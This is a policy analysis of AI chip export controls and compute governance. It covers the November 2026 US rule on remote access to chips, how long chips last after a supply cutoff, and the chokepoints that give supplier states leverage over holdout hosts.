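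Some of the movement could be into the coalition. The November rule covers data centres abroad, and the Carnegie Endowment's analysis of the Remote Access Security Act (2026) warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent directly from data centres in the United States. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that even a modest share of US cloud compute could already be raising China's computing power by more than 60 per cent. Such rentals would be a loophole in export controls, but they would help a scheme meant to identify who trains large models if US providers had to identify their customers, which they do not yet have to do.

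Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that if Washington lets Chinese companies rent through large US cloud providers, the ratio of installed US compute to the compute available to Chinese firms will fall from a peak of seven to one in 2027 to between three and five to one in 2030. If Washington strictly enforces the rules, the projected ratio in 2027 is twelve to one instead of six to one. The strict case also assumes less smuggling and no more licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, so rentals account for only part of the difference.

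### How to measure the speed of migration

The November rule is a good test of how fast rental customers move, because it took effect on a known date and mainly affects one group of tenants. The first results could appear in Malaysia's power figures. If Chinese tenants leave Johor and nobody replaces them, the data centres' share of electricity should fall within weeks. If American companies take over the chips, a possibility the Wall Street Journal raised, power use would hardly change, and analysts would have to look at lease announcements and vacancy rates instead.

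The rule is a poor test of where customers would go under a coalition, however, because it applies to US-controlled chips wherever they are. A Chinese company that leaves Johor gains nothing by renting the same chips in Jakarta. A coalition's checks would stop at its members' borders, so to learn how customers would respond, analysts need data from two neighbouring host countries, only one of which requires checks.

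The figures that Heim and Egan wanted cloud companies to report every six months would supply most of that data, especially if they included the large orders that customers abandon when asked to name their owners. If members began collecting these figures before the checks took effect, they could see whether a drop at home matched a rise elsewhere. Local providers in holdout countries would have no duty to report, so analysts would have to infer their activity from chip imports and power use.

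For chips, the measure to watch is the time between a recorded import and a rise in power use at the destination. Epoch AI's database of AI chip imports, last updated on 12 November, already lists imports by country. Comparing these with grid data for Jakarta and Bangkok would show whether vacant data halls fill in weeks or, as at Abilene, over half a year.

Building new data centers is the slowest way for compute to move and the easiest to track from outside, because construction is visible in satellite images. A useful measure for each hub is the share of announced megawatts that opens on time. Johor already has enough finished projects to calculate this. In the Gulf, the first evidence will be whether the 200 megawatts planned for 2026 start on schedule despite the war.

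## What happens to a gap when new chips stop: installed stock and chip lifespans

If customers start moving to a holdout, the states that control chip production can refuse to send it more chips. Heim and Egan treat this option as a fallback. The chips already in the holdout would keep working, and suppliers have no practical way to take them back. The effect of the cutoff depends on how fast the rest of the world adds compute and how long the holdout can keep its existing chips running.

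### A simple model

The holdout's stock changes each year as follows:

stock next year = stock now × (1 − failure rate) + deliveries

The failure rate is the share of chips that stop working for good each year. Suppose a holdout has 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, or 5 per cent of the world's roughly 50 million. It receives no more, while the stock everywhere else grows 2.6-fold a year.

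| End of year | Rest of the world | Holdout, no failures | Share | Holdout, 9% fail each year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 47.5 million | 2.5 million | 5% | 2.5 million | 5% |
| 2027 | 124 million | 2.5 million | 2.0% | 2.3 million | 1.8% |
| 2028 | 321 million | 2.5 million | 0.8% | 2.1 million | 0.6% |
| 2029 | 835 million | 2.5 million | 0.3% | 1.9 million | 0.2% |

The gap's share of total computing power falls sharply within two years, almost entirely because computing power grows elsewhere. The number of working chips in the gap falls slowly, and even at an annual failure rate of 9 per cent, which is probably an overestimate, three quarters of them are still running after three years.

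The 2.6-fold rate is the latest year's figure, and it may not last. Chip makers' quarterly sales of compute grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since, and Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If the rest of the world's computing power grew only 1.6-fold a year, the holdout's share would take two years instead of one to fall from 5 to 2 per cent. But the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and connections as well as speed, grew 4.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By that measure, the holdout's share would fall from 5 to about 1 per cent in a year.

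The holdout's working capacity would probably rise for a few months after the cut, because about a fifth of delivered chips are not yet running if installation takes three months. Some chips may also still arrive through smuggling. To keep the stock constant in the first year, smugglers would need to bring in 225,000 H100-equivalents if 9 per cent of chips fail annually, or 25,000 if 1 per cent do. Both figures are well below the roughly 660,000 already smuggled into China.

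### Shares for a race, chip counts for a treaty

Export controls aim mainly to preserve a lead, so the holdout's share of computing power is a better measure of success than its total stock. By that measure, cutting off new chips works within a year or two. But a cutoff may not stop a customer who needs only a fixed amount of compute. A Chinese military supplier looking for 50,000 chips could still find them in this holdout in 2029.

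A government concerned about the strongest models would also see results fairly soon. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the lowest estimate of the chips a frontier run needs will rise from 370,000 now to about 1.9 million at the end of 2027 and 9 million a year later. The holdout in the table could still meet that estimate after one year if one developer had nearly all its chips and could use them together, but it could not after two years.

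The result is different if the government is worried about a particular capability, such as helping to design a weapon, because the compute needed to reach it keeps falling. Even at the slowest estimate, a threefold drop each year, the holdout's 1.9 million remaining chips in 2029 could do what would have taken about 51 million in 2026. Two thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel that progress. A supply cut therefore keeps this danger much smaller than continued deliveries would, but the danger still grows.

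For a treaty that limits training, only the number of working chips matters. In 90 days the 1.9 million chips could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations, roughly 5,000 times the limit in MIRI's draft. With a limit that low, waiting for the chips to wear out would not work, so the other states would have to get them monitored, bought out or switched off.

### How often chips break

The 9 per cent failure rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. Faulty chips caused 148 of them and faults in the chips' memory another 72. Tom's Hardware scaled those 220 faults up to a year to get the annual rate of about 9 per cent, or roughly 27 per cent over three years.

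Zeoli (2026) argues in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that this was a misreading (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip Nvidia makes). Meta counted interrupted jobs, and most memory errors need only a restart and an instruction to stop using the damaged part of the memory. Zeoli prefers figures from Delta, a research cluster in Illinois, where technicians replaced six chips. That is a replacement rate of 0.36 per cent a year for the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, and 0.82 per cent for the H100.

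Zeoli is right about what Meta counted, but Delta's H100 figure is based on only two replacements among 608 chips over 146 days, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 per cent. Data from a larger cluster at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also suggests that serious faults are rare. Its 27,756 Nvidia V100s ran at more than 80 per cent utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4 per cent of them had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct.

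Oak Ridge's earlier Titan supercomputer did worse. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses records of 19,319 Titan GPUs over nearly seven years. In that time, 1,127 first failed by losing their connection to the rest of the machine and 3,093 through memory errors. Together these make up 22 per cent of the GPUs, or about 3.5 per cent a year if the failures were spread evenly. Cooling made a large difference. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and Goedecke notes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95 per cent of the GPUs in the lowest section survived three years. At six years, survival within that section ranged from above 90 per cent near the floor to just over 60 per cent at the top.

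Titan's chips are at least two generations older than anything a holdout would want, and newer chips draw more power and run hotter. An analyst quoted in Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* says some of them burn out. But none of the measured replacement rates is close to what the claim that AI chips last one to three years would imply. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, supports that claim with an assessment by an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced the quotation to a social media post by an anonymous investor, and thinks it probably came from a service that pays insiders by the hour for interviews. It is weak evidence compared with records from actual clusters.

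A yearly failure rate of 1 to 4 per cent is a reasonable guess for chips whose owner can get them repaired. After three years, 97 per cent of the holdout's chips would still work at the 1 per cent rate, and about 88 per cent at the 4 per cent rate.

### Old chips that lose money still compute

A chip's economic life ends when its owner would earn more by replacing it, which can happen long before the chip breaks and its physical life ends. This is because a data centre has only so much electricity, and a new chip does more computation with it. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

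The public dispute about chip lifespans is mostly about economic life, because it affects profits. A company spreads the cost of a chip over its expected useful life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip that costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. The large cloud companies mostly assume about six years. In January 2025 Amazon shortened its assumption for some servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry thinks two or three years is realistic and estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

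So far, the market has not borne out Burry's warning that AI chips would lose value fast. In December 2025, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) predicted that once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were plentiful, running H100s where power is scarce would make no economic sense at any rental price. It also doubted that owners could sell their old chips, since the only buyers with enough power and cooling would be the companies trying to sell. But chips stayed scarce. By October 2026, B200s were selling for 158 per cent of their original price, and A100s and H100s were keeping more of their value than expected, according to data from the price tracker Silicon Data reported in HardverFokusz's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026). In November, Duprey's *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (2026) found that rents for older chips also count against Burry's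 argument.

These prices reflect a shortage and could fall quickly if production catches up. Rajgopal's point holds whether prices rise or fall. The fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment is profitable.

Old chips keep a coverage gap open for as long as they work. Owners usually scrap working chips to replace them with newer ones, but a holdout cut off from supply has no newer chips to install. Its old chips become more valuable to it, and it keeps them in use until closer to the point of failure. Google and Microsoft withdrew several generations of Nvidia chips from rental at between seven and nine years old, and Zeoli says that none of them were withdrawn because the chips had stopped working, so a holdout could keep using its chips for at least that long.

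Developers do stop using chips for the largest training runs much sooner. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its day. For the five chip designs since the V100 that were no longer used for such models, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. Those developers could move to better chips, but a developer cut off from new chips could not. The figure therefore shows when its chips would become uncompetitive, but gives no reason to think they would become useless.

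A state can afford to run chips that a company would replace. At the power use of OpenAI's data centres, 100,000 H100s draw about 110 megawatts, which costs just under $100 million a year at 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting the same number of chips for a year would cost $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion at the prices Denain and Wu used. A government that wants a particular model and already has the chips is unlikely to stop because its electricity costs two or three times what a modern data centre would pay for the same work.

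### Repairs, spare parts and software

The replacement rates at Delta and Oak Ridge depended on willing suppliers. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) describes how Oak Ridge had to rework Titan's GPUs three times during the machine's life, with two of those rounds involving the mechanical assembly that holds the GPU.

Modern clusters also depend on outside repair. IBM saw hardware failures of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters and had to send many of the broken parts to the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). At those rates, with no repairs or replacements, between 16 and 48 per cent of the hardware would be left after three years. A real holdout would keep more than that, since local technicians can fix many faults, but the calculation shows how much a chip's long life depends on repair. In another cluster, of about 2,000 chips,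 the wait for outside servicing was the main limit on how quickly machines returned to work, according to *SIGMA* (2025).

A holdout cut off from new chips can replace failed ones with spares, but it has to set aside enough for the whole period. Users of the *SIGMA* cluster reserved backup machines against sudden faults, and simulators such as *AIReSim* (2026) can estimate how many a cluster needs for a given failure rate and repair time. To have 100,000 working chips after three years, the holdout would need to start with about 133,000 at a 9 per cent annual failure rate, or 102,500 at Delta's rate for H100s. It could also strip broken servers for parts, though repaired machines are less dependable. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again and were kept out of large training runs.

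Faults disrupt large runs most, because one faulty chip can stall thousands of others. Meta's run was interrupted about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 370,000 chips would stop roughly every eight minutes, so the developer would need software that keeps the run going when chips fail. Early warning also helps. The system described in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used temperature, power and error readings to predict some types of fault on a ByteDance cluster, typically 17 to 36 hours ahead, but it missed many others.

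Software support also ends eventually. Nvidia's chips depend on its CUDA software, and the version released in August 2025 dropped support for the V100's generation after eight years. Older versions still run, so the chip remains usable, but its owner loses compatibility with new programs and any further improvements. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) say that software updates can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Suppliers who want a cutoff to work faster would therefore have to withhold repairs, parts and updates as well as chips, and software is much easier to get across a border than a server.

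### Buying before the cut

A holdout that expects its supply to be cut off can buy chips early, but the only figures that come close to showing this are weak. After the US restricted chip exports in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, until a second round of rules stopped those sales in October 2023. Epoch AI estimates that H800 sales rose from about 32,000 in the second quarter of 2023 to 57,000 in the third, then fell to 20,000 in the fourth and ended. The third-quarter rise is weak evidence of a rush to buy because sales of the H100 and H200 grew almost as fast over the same period, by 72 per cent compared with 76 per cent for the H800. Chips were also scarce in 2023, so Chinese companies may have wanted to stockpile more than Nvidia could deliver.

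In the stock model, a holdout that doubles its stock just before its supply is cut delays the fall in its share by about nine months, the time the rest of the world takes to double its own. It also has twice as many chips as it otherwise would for as long as they last. Stockpiling therefore does little to keep a holdout competitive in a race, but it can greatly weaken a treaty. Its effect on customer checks also depends on where the chips are. The 600,000 or so H200s reported in storage in Hong Kong would be a reserve for whoever could install them.

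### Cutting now or in two years

Delaying a cutoff increases the holdout's number of chips far more than its share. The table compares stopping deliveries at the end of 2026 with stopping them at the end of 2028, for a holdout that keeps its 5 per cent share until deliveries stop and then loses 9 per cent of its chips a year.

| | Cut at end of 2026 | Cut at end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the holdout when deliveries stop | 2.5 million | 16.9 million |
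| Share of world compute two years later | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Chips still working three years after the cut | 1.9 million | 12.7 million |

The later column assumes that world compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year until 2030, which is doubtful given the limits on electricity. Slower growth would leave the holdout with fewer chips when new chips stop, but a larger share of world compute afterwards.

Cutting off new chips early matters most for a state that does not yet have enough for the run the coalition is worried about. A host with 100,000 H100-equivalents today could not complete a run of 10^27 operations in 90 days, which takes about 370,000. Two more years of growth would give it 676,000. A host with 2.5 million already has enough, and cutting it off now rather than later limits how many such runs it can do at once. A drawback of Heim and Egan's plan to collect figures every six months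 and act only if customers were leaving is that, at this growth rate, a holdout's stock grows by about 60 per cent between reports.

However, waiting to stop deliveries has advantages. A host that still expects chips has a reason to negotiate, and suppliers have little left to threaten once they stop deliveries. Stopping early also gives the host more time to find other suppliers. A credible warning before the first large delivery would avoid much of this problem.

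### Records that would settle the failure rate

Operators would have to count and publish how many chips they permanently remove each year, by model and age. One large operator could nearly settle the replacement rate for the H100, because the existing estimates are so far apart. In a cluster of 10,000, technicians would replace about 80 chips a year at Delta's rate and 900 at the rate people took from Meta's report.

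Many operators probably have the records already. The ByteDance tickets that Sun and colleagues studied list the chip, the type of fault and when it occurred, and often when staff closed the ticket. Only 41 per cent of the tickets concerned hardware. If staff also recorded whether each chip went back into service, the log could be used to calculate a failure rate. Oak Ridge has shown that such records can be published, since Ostrouchov and colleagues released Titan's service history along with their code.

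For a supply cut, the more useful figure is how many failed chips return to service only because the manufacturer repaired them. Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips could calculate this from their warranty returns. The closest real case is in China, where owners of smuggled H100s cannot openly send them back to Nvidia. Their losses since 2023 would show how long chips last under roughly the conditions a holdout would face, but the owners have good reason not to disclose them.

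## Whether the chip-supplying states hold enough leverage

A threat to stop selling chips to a holdout works only if nobody else will sell it comparable ones. At present hardly anyone else can, because making a leading AI chip depends on a few companies at four stages of production. Nearly all of these companies answer to the governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands.

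### Four chokepoints

American companies design most AI chips, and TSMC fabricates almost all of the leading ones in Taiwan. The other two chokepoints are memory and the machines that print circuits.

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits right beside the processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. South Korea's SK Hynix made the first HBM chip in 2013, and every major AI chip maker, including Huawei, now uses the technology, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* estimates that memory accounted for 63 per cent of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips at the end of 2025, compared with about 14 per cent for the processors themselves.

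Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Almost all of the most advanced ones come from the Dutch company ASML, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The last column of the table draws on Epoch AI's study of Huawei, updated in September 2026.

| Stage | Main companies | Government with the most direct control | How far China has got alone |
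|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States | Huawei's Ascend 950, new in 2026, has about half the speed of an H100 |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| Advanced memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT makes some HBM, about two generations behind |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | No comparable machines likely before 2030 |

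Washington can deny Nvidia chips to a host such as Malaysia without asking any other government. The long-term effect of a cut-off, however, depends on keeping China from building a substitute, and Washington cannot do that alone. The Netherlands, Japan (which makes other chip-making equipment) and South Korea would also have to hold to their restrictions for years.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

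Under the foreign direct product rule, US export rules apply to a chip designed in California, fabricated in Taiwan and installed in Johor, even if it never enters the United States. The rule covers goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory relies on American equipment, as every leading chip factory does. A fast enough AI chip from a Korean start-up therefore also falls under US rules if TSMC makes it.

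In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended this principle to more chip-making equipment and to HBM. It exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted their own controls, but not memory from South Korea. The United States thus used its own law to reach suppliers in partner countries that had not consented to controls.

Foreign-made goods are usually exempt from US export rules if American parts make up only a small share of their value, up to 25 per cent for most destinations. The November 2026 rule on remote access has no such threshold, as Morrison Foerster explains, so it still covers the chips after someone builds them into a server in Malaysia.

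These rules have failed badly at least once. Chinese companies may not use foreign factories to make advanced AI chips, but *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reports that TSMC made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Intermediary companies had hidden that Huawei was the customer. The dies were enough for almost 1.5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each.

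BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which requires factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence.

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

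BIS regulated the chips rather than simply reversing its old view that renting out computing power is not an export. A licence is now needed to send advanced chips to a data centre, or to put chips already there to a new use, if the data centre will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of more than 20 countries under arms embargo, including China.

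Suppose a Malaysian company has 5,000 H100s in Johor and rents 1,000 of them to a subsidiary of a Shanghai developer. The rented chips total about 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold.

Anyone who knows about the tenant needs a licence to sell the Malaysian company more chips for this service. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask. The company also needs a licence for the chips it already has, even if it bought them second-hand and has never dealt with an American firm, because the duty falls on whoever holds the chips when their use changes.

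The company was serving its tenant before the rule came out, so it has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. If it carries on without one, it may "face future export restrictions". BIS has no easy way to switch off chips in Johor, so it threatens the company's future chip supply to control how it uses the chips it already has.

Moving half the rented chips to a second building would not avoid the threshold if the two sites share resources and balance their workloads over a network, because the rule counts such "linked data centers" together. Two unconnected sites with 500 H100s each would stay below the threshold, at about 7.9 million TPP per site, but the tenant would find it harder to use them for one training run.

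The rule is less clear about how to count several small tenants. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies". If each tenant counts separately, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese firms without a licence, but if they count together, it would exceed the threshold with the second firm. Morrison Foerster advises industry to raise the counting method in comments on the rule, which are due by 19 January 2027.

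No licence is needed for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance could reasonably say that a cluster in Malaysia picks videos for TikTok users there. The same chips can also train a language model, so the exemption depends on what the chips are used for, which is the kind of information providers find hardest to get.

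A separate part of the rule restricts exports by destination, whoever the customers are. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The department can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

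The exemption gives US companies an advantage. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes a two-tier market in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google bring in chips without a licence while Singaporean operators have to apply. The exemption does not free the American companies from the rule on remote access, so they still need a licence to serve a Chinese tenant in Singapore above the threshold.

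Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, more chip licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It could also place the companies involved on the Entity List. None of these penalties is automatic, and the rule does not define what counts as tolerating evasion, so Washington could punish a small host country for conduct it overlooks in an important ally.

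### Who gets screened, and who does not

Data centres have to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. In practice, a Malaysian company has to investigate every large customer to find out whether it has a Chinese parent. No host government voted for this requirement, and Malaysia's trade minister planned to pass the US rules on to the country's 117 approved projects once Washington had officially communicated them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

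This is the strongest evidence so far that chip suppliers can get customer checks carried out in a state that has no law requiring them. A coalition that wanted the same checks in every holdout state could replace the test of a customer's home country with a test of size and keep the rest of the system.

At present, once the Johor company has established that a developer from London has no Chinese parent, it doesn't have to do anything more. It doesn't report the developer's name or the size of the training run to anyone. For a scheme meant to find dangerous training runs, the new rule therefore adds coverage only of the Chinese part of the market.

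According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using third countries to get around existing limits on chip sales. Extending it to everyone would need a different justification, because British or French developers would have to accept that a provider in Johor reports them to Washington because the chips are American.

### Caps, licences and private deals

The United States has also attached conditions to chips in other ways since the start of 2025.

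| Measure | What it limits | Customer checks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Number of chips per country | Secondary | Never enforced, now formally repealed |
| Approvals for Gulf companies, from 2025 | Sales to named buyers | Terms mostly unpublished | In use |
| H200 licences for China, January 2026 | Type and number of chips, and who uses them | Required, with a list of certain remote users | US approved sales, Beijing held them up |
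| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Compute for customers from listed countries | Required, to find those customers | In force |

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. The rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import high-end chips freely, countries under arms embargo could import practically none, and every other country had a quota. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota at 790 million TPP (total processing performance) per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which a country could double by making an agreement with the United States.

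These caps would have limited a coverage gap far more directly than any later measure. A frontier run now needs at least 370,000 H100-equivalents, and even a doubled quota would have been little more than a quarter of that, so no holdout could have bought enough under its quota, whatever its laws on customer checks. ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia, at about 90,000 H100-equivalents, would have taken up nearly all of a doubled quota. US cloud companies could apply for separate allowances, but US law can already reach them.

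The United States abandoned the caps after countries subject to them objected. The rule had placed Poland and several other EU members in the middle tier, alongside India and Switzerland. Amid protests from industry and US partners, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the caps but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which had drawn less notice.

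In January 2026 the United States tried to sell chips to China with conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made licences possible for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The total speed of the chips sold to China could not exceed half that of the same model sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment. A Chinese buyer that rented the chips out could not pass on AI models trained on them to anyone not covered by the licence without BIS's permission.

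On paper, these were the strictest customer checks any government had attached to chips, though BIS cannot inspect a data centre in Shanghai without Beijing's agreement. They also had little chance to take effect, because a supplier can set conditions only if the buyer's government still wants the chips. Forkast reports that US officials approved H200 sales to ten large Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, in May 2026, but the deals stalled while the companies waited for Chinese permission.

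In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, each full allocation would fill about one 100-megawatt data centre. The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Little else about the terms is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reports cover customers from countries other than China.

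Both companies wanted the chips badly, and the Emirates had already sided with the United States, so these approvals are weak evidence about a host that wants to keep Chinese customers. But they suggest that suppliers get the most detailed promises before the first big delivery, when the buyer has the most to lose.

### Could a holdout buy from Huawei?

Huawei is the only plausible large supplier outside US control. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much slower, so its expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would therefore supply less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 per cent if its output is at the top of Epoch AI's range and Nvidia's is at the bottom.

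Memory is the main limit. Epoch AI estimates that 750,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use ordinary memory, which delivers data more slowly and suits only some tasks, chiefly the stage in which a trained model processes a prompt. Another 430,000 use leftover Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled before the controls tightened, along with some smuggled in 2025. Only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of the year.

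With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China makes for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. China will be making more memory by then, but Nvidia will get about nine times as much computation out of each gigabyte as Huawei, compared with nearly three times now. McGuire reached similar figures a year earlier by a simpler method. Even if Huawei produced twice as much as most analysts expected, its output would be about 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Both analyses rely on the companies' published plans, so they are not fully independent.

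These percentages show that Huawei cannot replace Nvidia, but a holdout needs only enough chips for the run in question. Huawei's output for 2026 is more than twice the minimum for a frontier run. A 10^25-operation run needs only about 3,700 H100s, equivalent to less than half a per cent of that output. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C does about 60 per cent of the work of an H100 in practice, so a buyer would need more 910Cs than the conversion suggests, but still a tiny part of Huawei's production.

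Frontier training runs will probably outgrow what Huawei can supply. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year, 1 per cent of it in 2028 would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. By then, a frontier run may need 9 million. Chinese exports are therefore a serious problem for a treaty that sets a fixed limit on training, but a smaller one for a scheme that monitors the largest runs.

There is little sign so far that Huawei exports many AI chips. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence of any large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated. China was short of chips at home, and its companies found it easier to rent Nvidia chips abroad. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office withdrew the remark a day later. That month BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked breaking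 US export rules, since Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A data centre that wants any Nvidia chips has good reason to heed that warning.

Forecasts of China's chip supply over the next few years conflict. Wccftech's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand* relays a forecast from the brokerage Bernstein that Chinese supply could overtake Chinese demand by 2028, which would leave chips to sell abroad. McGuire argued the opposite, that supply grows steadily while demand grows exponentially. Bernstein's forecast deserves less weight because it is public only second-hand, without its assumptions. But McGuire also read China's refusal of US chips as a bargaining tactic, and Beijing was still holding up the H200s a year later, which looks more like a plan to guarantee Huawei's market at home.

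The November rule may create customers for Huawei. As long as Alibaba could rent Nvidia chips in Johor, it had no reason to ship Ascends there. If it loses that option, a Chinese-owned data centre abroad with Chinese chips becomes more attractive, especially for running trained models. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips move about the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar, which often limits how fast a model can write an answer.

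### Lost sales, reluctant allies and changes of mind

A supplier that cuts off a customer loses revenue. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China, according to McGuire, and supplied about 90 per cent of the country's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Forkast puts Nvidia's current share of the Chinese market at 8 per cent. The 90 and 8 per cent figures may not measure the same thing, but Nvidia has clearly lost most of a large market, and its customers there now have a reason to build their software around Huawei's chips.

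A smaller holdout costs less to cut off. If Nvidia sells 5.9 million chips this year at about $40,000 each, a host that buys 5 per cent of them spends roughly $12 billion. While chips are scarce, Nvidia would lose almost none of that revenue by cutting the host off, because other buyers would take the chips. In a glut it would lose nearly all of it and would lobby against the cutoff. Cutting off supply therefore costs least during a shortage like the present one, which is also when a host most fears losing its place in the queue.

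The US government now has a financial interest in chip sales to China. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* describes an arrangement under which the US Treasury takes 25 per cent of the proceeds. Critics say this breaks export control law and the rules on government fees. If the arrangement survives, officials who refuse a sale for security reasons will also be turning down revenue.

Allies carry a large part of the cost of keeping China's chip industry behind. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, and Dutch ministers have to defend lost sales there to their own voters. South Korea's memory makers have factories in China. None of these governments gains much from a customer-check scheme run from Washington, and a partner that resents one US measure can loosen its own controls in another area. Even close partners pushed back when Washington ranked them under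 the Diffusion Rule.

The allies' chokepoints are also vulnerable because almost all leading processors come from Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. A war over Taiwan would hurt China more, but it would also leave the coalition with few new chips to offer.

The host governments' replies to the November rule suggest that the leverage is real. Singapore's ministries said they did not condone companies that use the country to get around other countries' export controls, and asked about "trusted access" for Singaporean firms. The Straits Times reported that even Malaysia's prime minister, who refused to restrict Chinese investors, told parliament that the country had "no other choice" than to accept US terms for American companies if it wanted to advance its chip industry. A government that says this publicly would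 probably also accept customer checks on Nvidia chips if Washington asked for them in the same package.

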